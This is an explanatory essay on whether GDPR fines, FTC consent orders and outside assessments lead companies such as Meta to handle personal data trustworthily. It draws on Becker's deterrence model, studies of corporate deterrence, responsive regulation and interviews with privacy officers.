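# Do fines, consent orders and audits make companies handle personal data more trustworthily?

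## What regulators can do, and what trustworthy handling would mean

Data protection enforcement means making companies follow the rules on personal data, which is information about a person who is or can be identified. In the European Union, most of those rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Each member state has at least one data protection authority to enforce it. The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, fills much of the gap with its power over misleading and unfair business practices. Congress has passed narrower laws on subjects such as children's data, and some states have their own privacy laws.

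Authorities in the United States and Europe can fine companies and put them under binding orders. In the United States, such an order often lasts twenty years and requires the company to pay an outside firm to review its conduct. Meta, Google and Twitter (now X) have all spent years under such orders. Whether this oversight changed how they handle data is a separate question from whether it gave people a reason to trust them, because a company could improve without outsiders being able to tell.

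### Fines and bans under the GDPR

European privacy fines used to be small. In 2017 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Facebook €150,000 for tracking users for advertising, which was the most it could impose. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) write in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that large data companies often paid less in fines than they paid a single entry-level engineer in a year. They expected the GDPR to stop executives from seeing privacy violations as parking tickets.

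Article 83 of the GDPR sets the new ceilings on fines (the full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law). An authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures in duties such as security, record-keeping and reporting data breaches. The limit doubles to €20 million or 4% for violating the basic principles (including the conditions for valid consent), people's rights over their data, or the rules on sending data abroad, and for disobeying an authority's order.

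Above a turnover of €500 million, the percentage limits exceed the fixed sums, so a company's maximum fine grows with its size. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion. For a very small firm, €20 million could exceed everything it earns. Authorities therefore have to use a good deal of judgment. Each fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and they weigh the number of people affected, whether the company acted on purpose, its earlier infringements, its cooperation and any money it made from the breach. Where linked operations break several provisions, the total fine cannot exceed the limit for the most serious infringement.

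A fine alone does not end the practice it punishes. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can also order a company to change what it does by a set date, erase data, or stop sending data to a country outside the EU, and it can ban a kind of processing temporarily or permanently. A company that lives on advertising may fear such a ban more than a fine, because the ban cuts off the income itself, while a fine takes only a share of the previous year's. The same article lets authorities demand information, enter premises and carry out data protection audits themselves.

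Most large technology companies operate in every EU member state, but under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" they do not face 27 parallel investigations. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment is the lead authority for its cross-border processing. Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most cases against them. Other authorities can still handle a matter that affects people only in their own country, if the lead authority leaves it to them.

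In a cross-border case, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority does not accept the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within a month, and its decision binds the lead authority, so the other authorities can overrule a draft they consider too lenient. In exceptional circumstances, an authority can also act alone on its own territory for up to three months.

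These later stages all have deadlines of weeks or months, but the lead authority need only produce its draft "without delay". A slow lead authority can hold up a case for the whole Union, because the other authorities have little to object to until a draft exists. They can ask the Board for an urgent decision if an authority has failed to act, but they must show an urgent need. Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes that critics have long complained of delays, and the EU has now responded with a regulation on procedure, in force since 1 January 2026. McMahon's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* gives its deadline as 15 months, which authorities can extend by 12. According to Matheson, the regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, so all cross-border fines so far came from the older procedure, which will go on producing decisions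 for some years.

### Why a first FTC case usually brings no fine

In American federal law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which long predates the internet, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to the FTC (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. In privacy cases, deception usually means that a company broke a promise, often one in its own privacy policy. It is therefore hard to bring a deception case against a company that promises little, and unfairness is a poor substitute because the injury in a privacy case is often difficult to show.

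The FTC normally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. It can instead obtain an order. A company that wants to settle signs a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC publishes the terms for thirty days of public comment and then decides whether to make them final. Each violation of a final order exposes the company to a penalty of up to $53,088 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but there was no federal cost-of-living adjustment for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). If a company keeps failing to obey the order, each day counts as a separate offence, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. A federal district court, rather than the FTC, sets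 the amount.

The first case creates a duty, and the company can be fined only in a second case, for breaking that duty. Critics call this one free "bite at the apple". A commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, IAPP (2018), suggests that companies may get more than one. The FTC has to show that a company broke the terms of its own order, and the next privacy failure is often a kind that nobody thought to include. The commentary treats consent orders as contracts in which the company's experienced lawyers have worked to narrow every clause.

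The FTC can get around the gap by seeking penalties for a knowing breach of one of its trade rules, or from a company that knew the agency had already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else. Some statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, carry penalties from the first offence. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million under that act, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. Refunds to consumers have become harder to win since 2021, when the Supreme Court, in a case about the lender AMG, closed the route the FTC had mostly used. The main route left for a plain Section 5 case requires a final order first, and then proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

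State laws can penalise a first offence, and they usually set penalties per violation. Under the best-known one, California's, the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2025), fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 for making it needlessly hard to opt out of the sale of personal data, and for sharing data with advertising companies without the necessary contract terms. Burstein, Hutnik and colleagues (2025), in *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda*, calculated that $382,500 of the fine related to 153 consumers, or $2,500 each, which was then the basic maximum for an unintentional violation. The agency did not explain the other $250,000. Honda also had to simplify its request process, train staff, and consult a designer about how the forms work for users.

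The maximums rose in January 2025 to $2,663, and to $7,988 for the more serious violations, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). In August 2026 the agency fined the data broker LocateSmarter $79,890 under the same act, exactly thirty times the lower maximum. Only a handful of people had asked the company to stop selling their data, and the law firm Paul, Weiss cites the case as evidence that a case involving only a few consumers can lead to a significant penalty.

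California's formula is based on the number of violations and doesn't include the size of the company, so a very large firm pays little if the agency can identify only 153 people. Had the agency identified 153,000, the same rate would have produced a fine of $382.5 million. Under the GDPR, the number of people affected is one factor among many, and the maximum fine depends on the company's revenue.

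### Inside a consent order

The FTC usually issues consent orders itself. In a consent decree, the two sides agree on a settlement and a court then makes it binding (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consent decree*). Facebook (now Meta) agreed to both in July 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) combined a $5 billion penalty for alleged breaches of an earlier order with a new and much longer set of duties. The 2019 order is more demanding than most, but it has all the standard parts.

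The order first bars Facebook from misrepresenting how it collects, uses or discloses personal information, how much users can control that information, or which outside parties can access it. This ban is the oldest element of such orders and follows directly from the law on deception. It restricts what the company tells people about its data collection, but not what it collects.

The next several clauses each respond to a particular practice that Facebook had engaged in or might engage in. The company needs a user's express consent before it shares private information beyond what the user's settings allow. With some exceptions, it must delete information from its own servers within 120 days after a user deletes it. It may not create new face-recognition templates for certain users without their consent.

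The privacy program is the longest part. Facebook must write down its risks every year, design safeguards against them, test the safeguards and train its staff. Before it launches or changes a product, it must carry out a privacy review. Where the risk is material, it must also state in writing what data the product will collect, what users will be told about it, and what could go wrong. The statement must list any safeguards the company knew of but did not adopt, with the reason for each, which helps anyone who later wants to know whether a bad outcome was an accident.

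Every two years an outside assessor reviews the program and reports to the FTC. Facebook chooses the assessor, though an FTC official can refuse the choice, and Facebook may not withhold material facts. If the company confirms that an outside party misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the incident within thirty days. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg in 2019, has to certify compliance every quarter. He may rely solely on his own knowledge, summaries of the privacy reviews and incident reports, and certificates signed by his subordinates, so much of the value of his certification depends on theirs.

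The FTC can also check Facebook's compliance itself by demanding further reports under oath within fourteen days, interviewing employees who agree to it, and posing as a customer. Facebook has to keep any document that calls its compliance into question.

This order lasts the standard twenty years, but the term restarts whenever the government files a complaint in federal court alleging a new violation. The order also has features that older ones lacked, including a board committee of independent directors that meets the assessor every quarter without management present.

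### Audit, assessment and attestation

Calling the biennial review an audit, as people often do, overstates what it does. According to IAPP, an audit measures a company against criteria that someone else set in advance. An assessment like those in the older FTC orders certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself. In an attestation, as accountants use the term, an outside firm gives an opinion on whether a statement by management is fair.

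If a rule requires a company to delete users' location records after 90 days, an auditor can search its servers for older ones. If the company's policy is instead to delete the records when they are "no longer needed", an assessor can check that someone decides when that is and that the deletions follow, but the company could decide it needs the data for ten years and still pass. When an outside firm attests to management's claim that its deletion controls work, the value of the firm's opinion depends on whether it tested the controls thoroughly or only read documents and talked to the people who wrote them.

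Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer whose 2018 paper IAPP describes, pointed out that the weaker forms of review can become circular, with the company asserting that its privacy program is reasonable and the assessor certifying the program based on that assertion. The 2019 Facebook order partly addresses this. The assessor must list the evidence examined, explain why it is sufficient, and identify gaps and weaknesses, and may not base any finding primarily on what management says. The order also requires the program to include certain elements, which give the assessor something close to fixed criteria. But Facebook still identifies the risks and designs most of the safeguards, so the review is still an assessment, though a stricter one. These requirements don't show how well assessors do the work in practice.

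### Compliance, reliability and trust

Suppose that the assessor finds no gaps. The company has then complied, and it is tempting to conclude that it deserves trust.

One clause of the Facebook order shows why that does not follow. Users had given Facebook their phone numbers to protect their accounts, for example to receive a login code. The FTC's order forbids the company to use those numbers for advertising, but the clause covers only numbers that Facebook obtained before the order took effect. Facebook could use later numbers for advertising without breaching that clause, as long as it did not mislead anyone and met its other duties. Someone who gives a number for security would probably see no difference between the two groups. Complying means doing what a text requires, and the text always leaves some conduct uncovered. A company can also meet the text with policies and forms while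 using data as it did before, which is called paper compliance.

A second possibility is that the company handles data well because it expects to be penalized if it does not. This reliability is worth having, since users care what happens to their messages and may not mind much whether the company acts from virtue or fear. But it lasts only as long as the threat of a penalty and extends only about as far as the threat does. It can end when an order expires, when a regulator loses staff or changes its priorities, or when a new product raises a question that the old clauses do not cover.

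Trustworthy handling goes further and means reliably using data in ways that people have been told about and would accept, even when nobody is checking. Disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can openly describe, on page 40 of a policy, a use that its customers would reject if they read about it. A company can also be trustworthy without a spotless record, because filing a report late breaks a rule but may give users no cause for worry.

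In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that they can judge. She was also sceptical of many accountability measures, arguing that detailed targets and reporting duties can lead professionals to serve whatever is easy to measure and lose sight of the purpose of their work. She called instead for "intelligent" accountability, with informed and independent judgment of the work itself.

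Her argument applies to consent orders, which consist largely of programs, certificates and reports. These could be the right sort of evidence or an example of what worried her. Motives are hard to observe, especially in a corporation, so the practical test has to be how a company behaves in areas its order does not mention and how it behaves after the supervision ends.

### Four links between a penalty and a reason for trust

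Enforcement can give people reason to trust a previously careless company only if someone detects the violation, an authority punishes it, the company changes its practice, and outsiders can verify the change.

Misuse of personal data is hard to detect because it happens on a company's own servers. A person can notice a confusing opt-out form, as in the Honda case, but cannot see an engineer copy a database table. Authorities depend on complaints, journalists, researchers, breach notices and their own inquiries, and much misuse leaves no trace that any of these would find. To punish the misuse they do find, authorities need a legal basis and the will to use it. In Europe, a case may have to wait for the lead authority's draft decision. In the United States, a penalty may depend on whether the company was already under an order.

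A company changes its practice when it changes what it collects, keeps, shares or infers. New policies and a larger privacy staff may lead to such a change, but they are not enough to show one. On verification, IAPP reported in 2018 that the assessments under FTC orders were not public, and that advocacy groups had to file freedom of information requests to get heavily redacted copies. If a regulator reads the full text and is satisfied, users still have to rely on its judgment, which gives them only an indirect reason to trust the company.

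Weaknesses in this chain compound. If each of the four links held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about one case in four. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real links are not independent, since a good outside check also helps to detect the next violation. Penalties can also work on companies that no authority has caught, when their managers see a rival fined and change course. Lawyers call this general deterrence, and they call the effect on the penalized company specific deterrence. For general deterrence to work, managers have to believe that detection and punishment are likely, and the public still needs some way to see the result.

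The links also differ in what happens when they fail. If detection, punishment and change all work but verification fails, people's data are safer, and they have no good reason to believe it. If detection fails, the company's record looks as clean as it would if the company had reformed. A long period without a new recorded violation is therefore weak evidence of reform unless we know how hard anyone was looking for violations.

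## The case that penalties work if they are large and likely enough

Supporters of heavy penalties assume that a company, whether or not it cares about privacy, weighs what it would gain from misusing data against what it expects to lose. They want regulators to raise the expected loss until misuse is unprofitable. If a company pays a fine and carries on as before, they conclude that the fine was too small or that managers thought another one unlikely. Supporters could explain away any failure this way, so their position is worth testing only if it comes with a figure for how large and how likely a penalty has to be, which the economics behind it supplies.

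### Becker's offender

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set aside theories that treated offenders as a different kind of person. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money into something else, and he meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery. If Y is what an offence brings in, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money, the offender's expected utility is

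p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average result, this comes to Y minus p times f. A 10% chance of losing €10 million then deters exactly as much as a 50% chance of losing €2 million.

Becker noted a common belief among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment deters offenders more than its severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk, while those who dislike it respond more to severity. Companies are hard to classify because diversified shareholders can be nearly indifferent to the risks one firm takes, but managers usually aren't, since their jobs depend on that firm.

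Catching offenders costs public money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of paying it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Becker noted that judges or juries might be unwilling to convict under such a policy. The GDPR rules it out by capping fines at 4% of turnover and requiring them to be proportionate. Once a European authority has reached the cap, it can make fines a stronger deterrent only by making them more likely or imposing them sooner.

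Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given what prevention costs. A fine based on the harm would let a company go ahead with a violation whenever it gained more than the fine. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and anyone who takes that right seriously will want the penalty to exceed the gain, so that companies cannot pay to violate it.

European officials were complaining about the size of fines well before the GDPR applied. In 2014, when the CNIL fined Google €150,000, the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, calculated that this was 0.0003% of the company's worldwide turnover and called it "pocket money". Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas (2021) recount the episode in *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice*. Of the purposes that a data protection fine might serve, including retribution, compensation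 and the expression of public disapproval, they judged deterrence the most relevant. They also doubted that higher maximum fines were enough, because in their view Ireland's authority had failed to act against the American technology giants.

### How large is large enough

A company that reasons as Becker supposed will comply if

p × F × d + L > G

G is the gain from the violation, p is the chance of a fine, F is the size of the fine, and L is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers who leave. The factor d adjusts for delay, since money due later is worth less today. For a payment due in t years at a discount rate r, d = 1 / (1 + r)^t.

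A hypothetical company would gain €1.2 billion, in today's money, by using its customers' data unlawfully. It puts the chance of a fine at 50%, expects to pay after five years, and discounts future sums at 8% a year. Each euro of a certain fine would cost it about 68 cents in today's money, and the 50% chance halves that to 34 cents. Leaving other losses aside, the fine has to exceed €1.2 billion / 0.34, or about €3.5 billion, to deter the company.

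If the company has a turnover of €50 billion, the GDPR's 4% ceiling limits the fine to €2 billion. The expected cost of that fine today is about €680 million, so the company is about €520 million better off breaking the law, even if it assumes the authority will impose the maximum.

| Chance of a fine | Years until payment | Fine needed | Within the €2 billion ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | €3.5 billion | No |
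| 50% | 2.5 | €2.9 billion | No |
| 100% | 5 | €1.8 billion | Yes |
| 100% | 2.5 | €1.5 billion | Yes |

Doubling the chance of a fine halves the amount needed to deter the company, while halving the delay cuts it by less than a fifth. At a 50% chance, the fine would have to be €2.4 billion even if the company paid it on the day of the violation. No authority can make a fine certain, but with a five-year wait it would have to raise the chance to about 88% for €2 billion to be enough. With the same wait and a 10% chance, the fine would have to be €17.6 billion, more than a third of the company's turnover.

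Speed matters more than the table shows, because an authority that acts sooner can also order the company to stop sooner. If the €1.2 billion comes in evenly over the five years, and the authority now acts halfway through or not at all, the company has a 50% chance of losing half its gain. Its expected gain then falls to €900 million and the fine needed falls to about €2.2 billion, slightly more than the authority can impose.

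Charging interest on a penalty can remove the incentive to delay payment. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the sum grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, and that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thinks an appeal could take three or four years. For a company that discounts future costs at 8% a year, losing after a four-year appeal would cost about $29 billion in today's money, compared with $25 billion if it paid immediately. But the interest began only with the judgment, a decade after the election for which Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data.

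### Losses beyond the fine

In the invented example, other losses worth €520 million today would close the gap that the ceiling leaves. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a research review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), describes reputational damage as a potentially powerful deterrent for public companies. How well it deters privacy violations depends on whether customers can leave. People can easily switch shopping sites, but they may stay on a social network they distrust because all their friends are on it.

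Share-price losses are easy to count twice. When a company loses €3 billion in market value on news of an investigation, part of the loss reflects the fine investors expect, and only the rest belongs in L. Some of the rest may be future profit from the unlawful practice that investors now expect the company to lose.

According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), the state's lawyers asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change its ways only if the sum affected its stock. After the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the shares traded 2% higher. Investors may have been relieved that the sum was not $40 billion, and Meta was due to report its earnings that afternoon. Still, $25 billion was only 1.7% of Meta's market value, which Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*, put at $1.46 trillion that August.

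Under Becker's condition, a penalty has to exceed the gain from the violation, whatever its effect on the share price. A penalty that investors barely notice can therefore be enough if the practice brought in little. If the practice was the core of the business, even a penalty that seriously hurts the whole company can be too small. The GDPR's ceiling has the same weakness as New Mexico's test, because it depends on the company's size rather than its profit from the violation.

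### How one penalty changes later decisions

On this theory, a fine already paid affects a company's later conduct only by changing what its managers expect, because the money is gone whatever the company does next. Specific deterrence works if the fined company's managers now think that the regulator is watching and that a repeat violation would cost more.

General deterrence could matter more, because most companies will never face an investigation. Torrez called the New Mexico judgment "an unambiguous message" to Silicon Valley. But it will deter managers elsewhere only if they think the case resembles their own situation. Hendricks reports that the judge relied on 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years. A data broker that has never made any promises may see little risk to itself from such a case.

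A rival's fine can also weaken deterrence. Managers who had feared ruin may see the rival recover within a quarter and decide that the risk is bearable.

The calculation also assumes that managers can estimate the fine in advance. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and the jury found almost 44 million violations, so the maximum was about $219.5 billion. Meta proposed no more than $3.45 billion and argued that a massive fine would be unconstitutional because the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. The maximum is more than sixty times Meta's figure. Managers who made the original decisions could hardly have estimated the fine, and optimistic ones would have guessed low.

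### What studies of corporate deterrence found

Criminologists have studied deterrence across many kinds of corporate offending, from pollution to price-fixing. Simpson and colleagues pooled the results, including any company conduct punishable under criminal, civil or administrative law. They finished searching for studies in the summer of 2012, so none of the evidence concerns the GDPR.

Studies of punitive sanctions alone show no consistent effect on offending. Across ten company-level results, the average correlation between sanctions and less offending was 0.083, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so chance could explain the result. Two results from studies that followed companies over time averaged −0.053, which points to slightly more offending after punishment, but chance could explain that too. In studies that looked at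 several kinds of intervention together, the average across six company-level results was 0.114. This was just statistically significant, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.22.

Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies, sorted into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of measures. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The paper suggested that regular inspections with some cooperation or education may have a substantial impact, and that a mixture of measures would probably have the largest. It compared the mixture to the "responsive regulation" of the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a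 regulator starts with persuasion and escalates when a company will not cooperate.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that fines alone fail and combinations succeed. In the 2014 figures, the ranges for punitive sanctions and for combinations overlap almost completely, so the two could easily be equally effective. The correlation of 0.114 is small, accounting for little more than 1% of the variation in offending. It comes from studies that observed companies at only one time, so they cannot establish whether the enforcement came before the good behaviour. Of 25 average effects that Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence and four were significant. Effects tended to be stronger in studies with weaker designs.

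Bias also runs in the other direction. Regulators punish the worst offenders most, so data from a single point in time can make fines look useless, or even harmful, where they work. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praised the 2016 analysis as diligent but noted the limits of the studies it drew on. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which maps research of this kind, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

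A defender of heavy fines can fairly reply that these studies provide little evidence about them. Simpson and colleagues observe that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If so, most of the research measured penalties too small or too unlikely to meet Becker's condition. That research doesn't refute his theory, but there is also little evidence that penalties meeting the condition work.

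The evidence on individuals is more encouraging. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, a systematic review of anti-corruption measures, found that a higher chance of detection reduced corrupt practices and that harsher sanctions reduced the offering and taking of bribes. The review drew on randomised experiments, some of them with students, so its results may not apply to company executives.

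### Managers decide, shareholders pay

A company's managers make its decisions, but its shareholders usually pay the fine. Suppose a product manager at the invented company owns 0.01% of the shares and gets a €3 million bonus for launching the unlawful practice. A fine of €3.5 billion, just enough to deter the company as a whole, would cost the manager €350,000 through those shares, or about €120,000 after the same allowance for chance and delay. The manager would still profit from the violation, and may have changed jobs before the authority reaches a decision.

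Supporters of corporate fines answer that shareholders and boards can put pressure on managers. A board that fears a €3.5 billion fine has good reason to tie bonuses to compliance, reclaim past pay and dismiss people, and it can find out who decided what more easily than a regulator can. This works only if the board learns of the practice in time and has power over the people responsible. A founder who holds most of the votes can replace the board. But a founder with a tenth of the shares would bear €350 million of the fine, so the objection is strongest where the people responsible are salaried managers.

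The alternative is to make executives personally liable. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to leniency for white-collar crime, reports that individual prosecutions accompany only 27% of the leniency agreements that companies reach with prosecutors. It also cites evidence that pursuing senior individuals more and fining companies less would be the best deterrent. That fits Becker's model, since a person with one career and one reputation probably dislikes risk more than a shareholder with a hundred investments. A modest personal penalty might then deter as much as a very large corporate one.

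Privacy regulators have occasionally held executives personally responsible. When the FTC acted against the alcohol delivery service Drizly in 2022 over a data breach, it bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, as well as the company. Rellas must set up a security program at any later business he runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people. In New Mexico, the order to pay $25 billion is against Meta, even though many of the 26 deceptive statements came from Mark Zuckerberg and the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. The judge quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wanted users to have a chance to change their privacy settings but no encouragement to do so.

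Personal liability also has drawbacks. In a large company, dozens of people may contribute to a decision, and a prosecutor may find it easiest to blame whoever signed the form. Capable people may turn down jobs as privacy officers. An employer may also reimburse a fined executive, unless the law forbids it.

The risk to record-keeping seems the most serious, because managers who could be punished for a known danger have a reason not to write it down. The 2019 Facebook order depends on staff listing the safeguards they knew of and did not adopt, and under strict personal liability that list would be evidence against them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by penalising individuals for false or missing records rather than for bad outcomes, so that an honest account of a risk would protect the manager who wrote it.

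## The case that long supervision changes a company from within

A fine ends when the company pays it, but the accompanying order may last twenty years. Supporters of long supervision think the order does more good than the fine because it changes who has power inside the company. They see a company as a group of people who disagree, not as the single decision-maker in Becker's model. Some of these people already want to handle data carefully, but they tend to lose arguments because caution costs money and delays products.

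### How an order is meant to work

Suppose a product team wants to use customers' location records for a new kind of advertising. Without a consent order, the privacy officer can object that customers would dislike it, and the head of advertising can reply that it would bring in revenue. Under an order, the company has a legal duty to run a privacy program and faces penalties if it doesn't. The privacy officer can then object that the plan could make the company liable, which is harder for the head of advertising to dismiss.

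The duty also helps the privacy officer get money. In *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013), one American officer said that few colleagues understood the subject, so a request for $500,000 to research opt-in consent "ain't happening". Under an order, that research can become part of the cost of obeying the law.

The team then has to complete a written privacy review while it can still change the design. The law firm Kelley Drye (2019) points out that the reviews in the 2019 Facebook order slow down new uses of data and open them to deliberation, but do not forbid them. A written warning also makes going ahead riskier, because an investigator may later find the warning.

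Finally, a senior officer certifies that the company is complying. That officer will want assurances from subordinates, who will in turn want the open warnings resolved. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, so an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can be prosecuted, as can the company. This partly answers the complaint that shareholders pay for managers' decisions. But a prosecutor has to prove that the officer knew the certificate was false, which is hard if subordinates told the officer little.

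Employees may also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. The 2019 settlement with the credit bureau Equifax, over a breach affecting 147 million people, set up an email hotline for employees to report security concerns to the FTC. Kelley Drye notes that the Facebook order of the same week had nothing similar.

### Responsive regulation

The theory behind this account comes largely from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite had watched inspectors in nursing homes and coal mines, and the book concludes that regulators achieve more by backing law-abiding people inside an organisation than by punishing offenders directly. One nursing home administrator said that without the inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor". Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair,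 and ask the inspector to insist on it.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that a regulator begin by cooperating, punish a company that cheats, and forgive one that reforms. They arrange the sanctions in a pyramid, which in their main example rises from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and, at the top, permanent loss of the company's licence. Most cases should end near the bottom. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only weapon is closing a business will seldom dare to use it, and companies know this. Severe penalties must still be available because they give companies a reason to cooperate earlier.

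On this view, it is less scandalous that the FTC usually doesn't fine a company in a first case, because the consent order is a middle step, with civil penalties above it if the company disobeys. The top of the FTC's enforcement pyramid is weaker, because American companies generally don't need a licence to process personal data and so can't lose one. A European authority's power to ban a kind of processing is closer to revoking a licence.

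The strategy also depends on repeated dealings. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-maximising company that the regulator will deal with only once. A twenty-year order ensures repeated dealings, but the threat of punishment shrinks as the order nears its end. Suppose a company caught cheating would face €100 million a year in extra supervision costs for the rest of its order. At a discount rate of 8%, those costs have a present value of about €980 million with twenty years left, and about €180 million with two years left. The 2019 Facebook order partly offsets this decline with a clause that restarts the term after a new court complaint.

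A consent order most resembles what the book calls enforced self-regulation, which relies on a company's own inspectors because they can see more than the government's. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Insiders can also set traps, as when a quality manager at a drug company slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. A privacy team could similarly plant dummy customer records and watch who opens them.

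Companies that can police themselves may not want to, so Ayres and Braithwaite propose requiring it. Under their scheme, each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. The head of compliance must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance group, and is criminally liable for failing to do so.

FTC orders adopt only part of this. The company designs its own privacy program and can be penalised for failing to run it, but the FTC does not normally approve the program beforehand, and a privacy officer has no general duty to report being overruled. If a privacy officer loses the argument over location records, nobody outside the company may find out.

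Outsiders also play little part in this supervision. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part alongside the state and the business. Privacy groups can comment on a proposed FTC order, but by 2018 IAPP had found no evidence that the agency had ever adopted a privacy suggestion from those comments.

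### What privacy officers told researchers

The best-known evidence that privacy staff can gain influence comes from interviews by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. A 1994 study of seven American companies had found that executives paid little attention to privacy and left it to middle managers, one of whom admitted that "we just try something". Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* reported the first sustained study since then, based on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders. The officers came from nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. By 2013 the project had grown to more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe, including some with regulators and outside lawyers.

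The leading American privacy officers belonged to senior management and could take problems to the board. They spent about half their time with people outside the company, such as officials, advocates and other privacy officers. One had twenty full-time privacy staff and directed 300 more employees who worked inside the business units. Another company had thirty to forty full-time staff and 400 part-time. These embedded employees could raise a problem while a product was still being designed.

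The officers said specific privacy statutes had played only a limited part in this. They gave more weight to the FTC, whose ban on unfair and deceptive practices has no fixed checklist, and to state laws that made companies disclose data breaches. Because the rules were vague and customers' expectations kept changing, executives deferred to their privacy officers. One officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant.

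Discussing their 2015 book with the law professor Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan said that they had done over 100 interviews across five countries and that privacy officers were strongest at leading companies in the United States and Germany. In France and Spain, despite comprehensive data protection laws, the work was more often a matter of checking boxes. In Britain, privacy officers came from lower levels of management. A strict law alone does not seem to give privacy staff a say in product decisions.

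The interviews are limited as evidence for consent orders. The researchers chose admired companies, most of them large, and warned that the findings might not apply to others. Privacy officers also have a motive to describe their jobs as influential, though the researchers checked their accounts against internal documents and talked to engineers. Most importantly, the study did not compare companies under orders with similar companies that had none. It can show that privacy staff gained power while the FTC was becoming more active, but not how much of that power came from orders rather than from customers, the press or breach laws.

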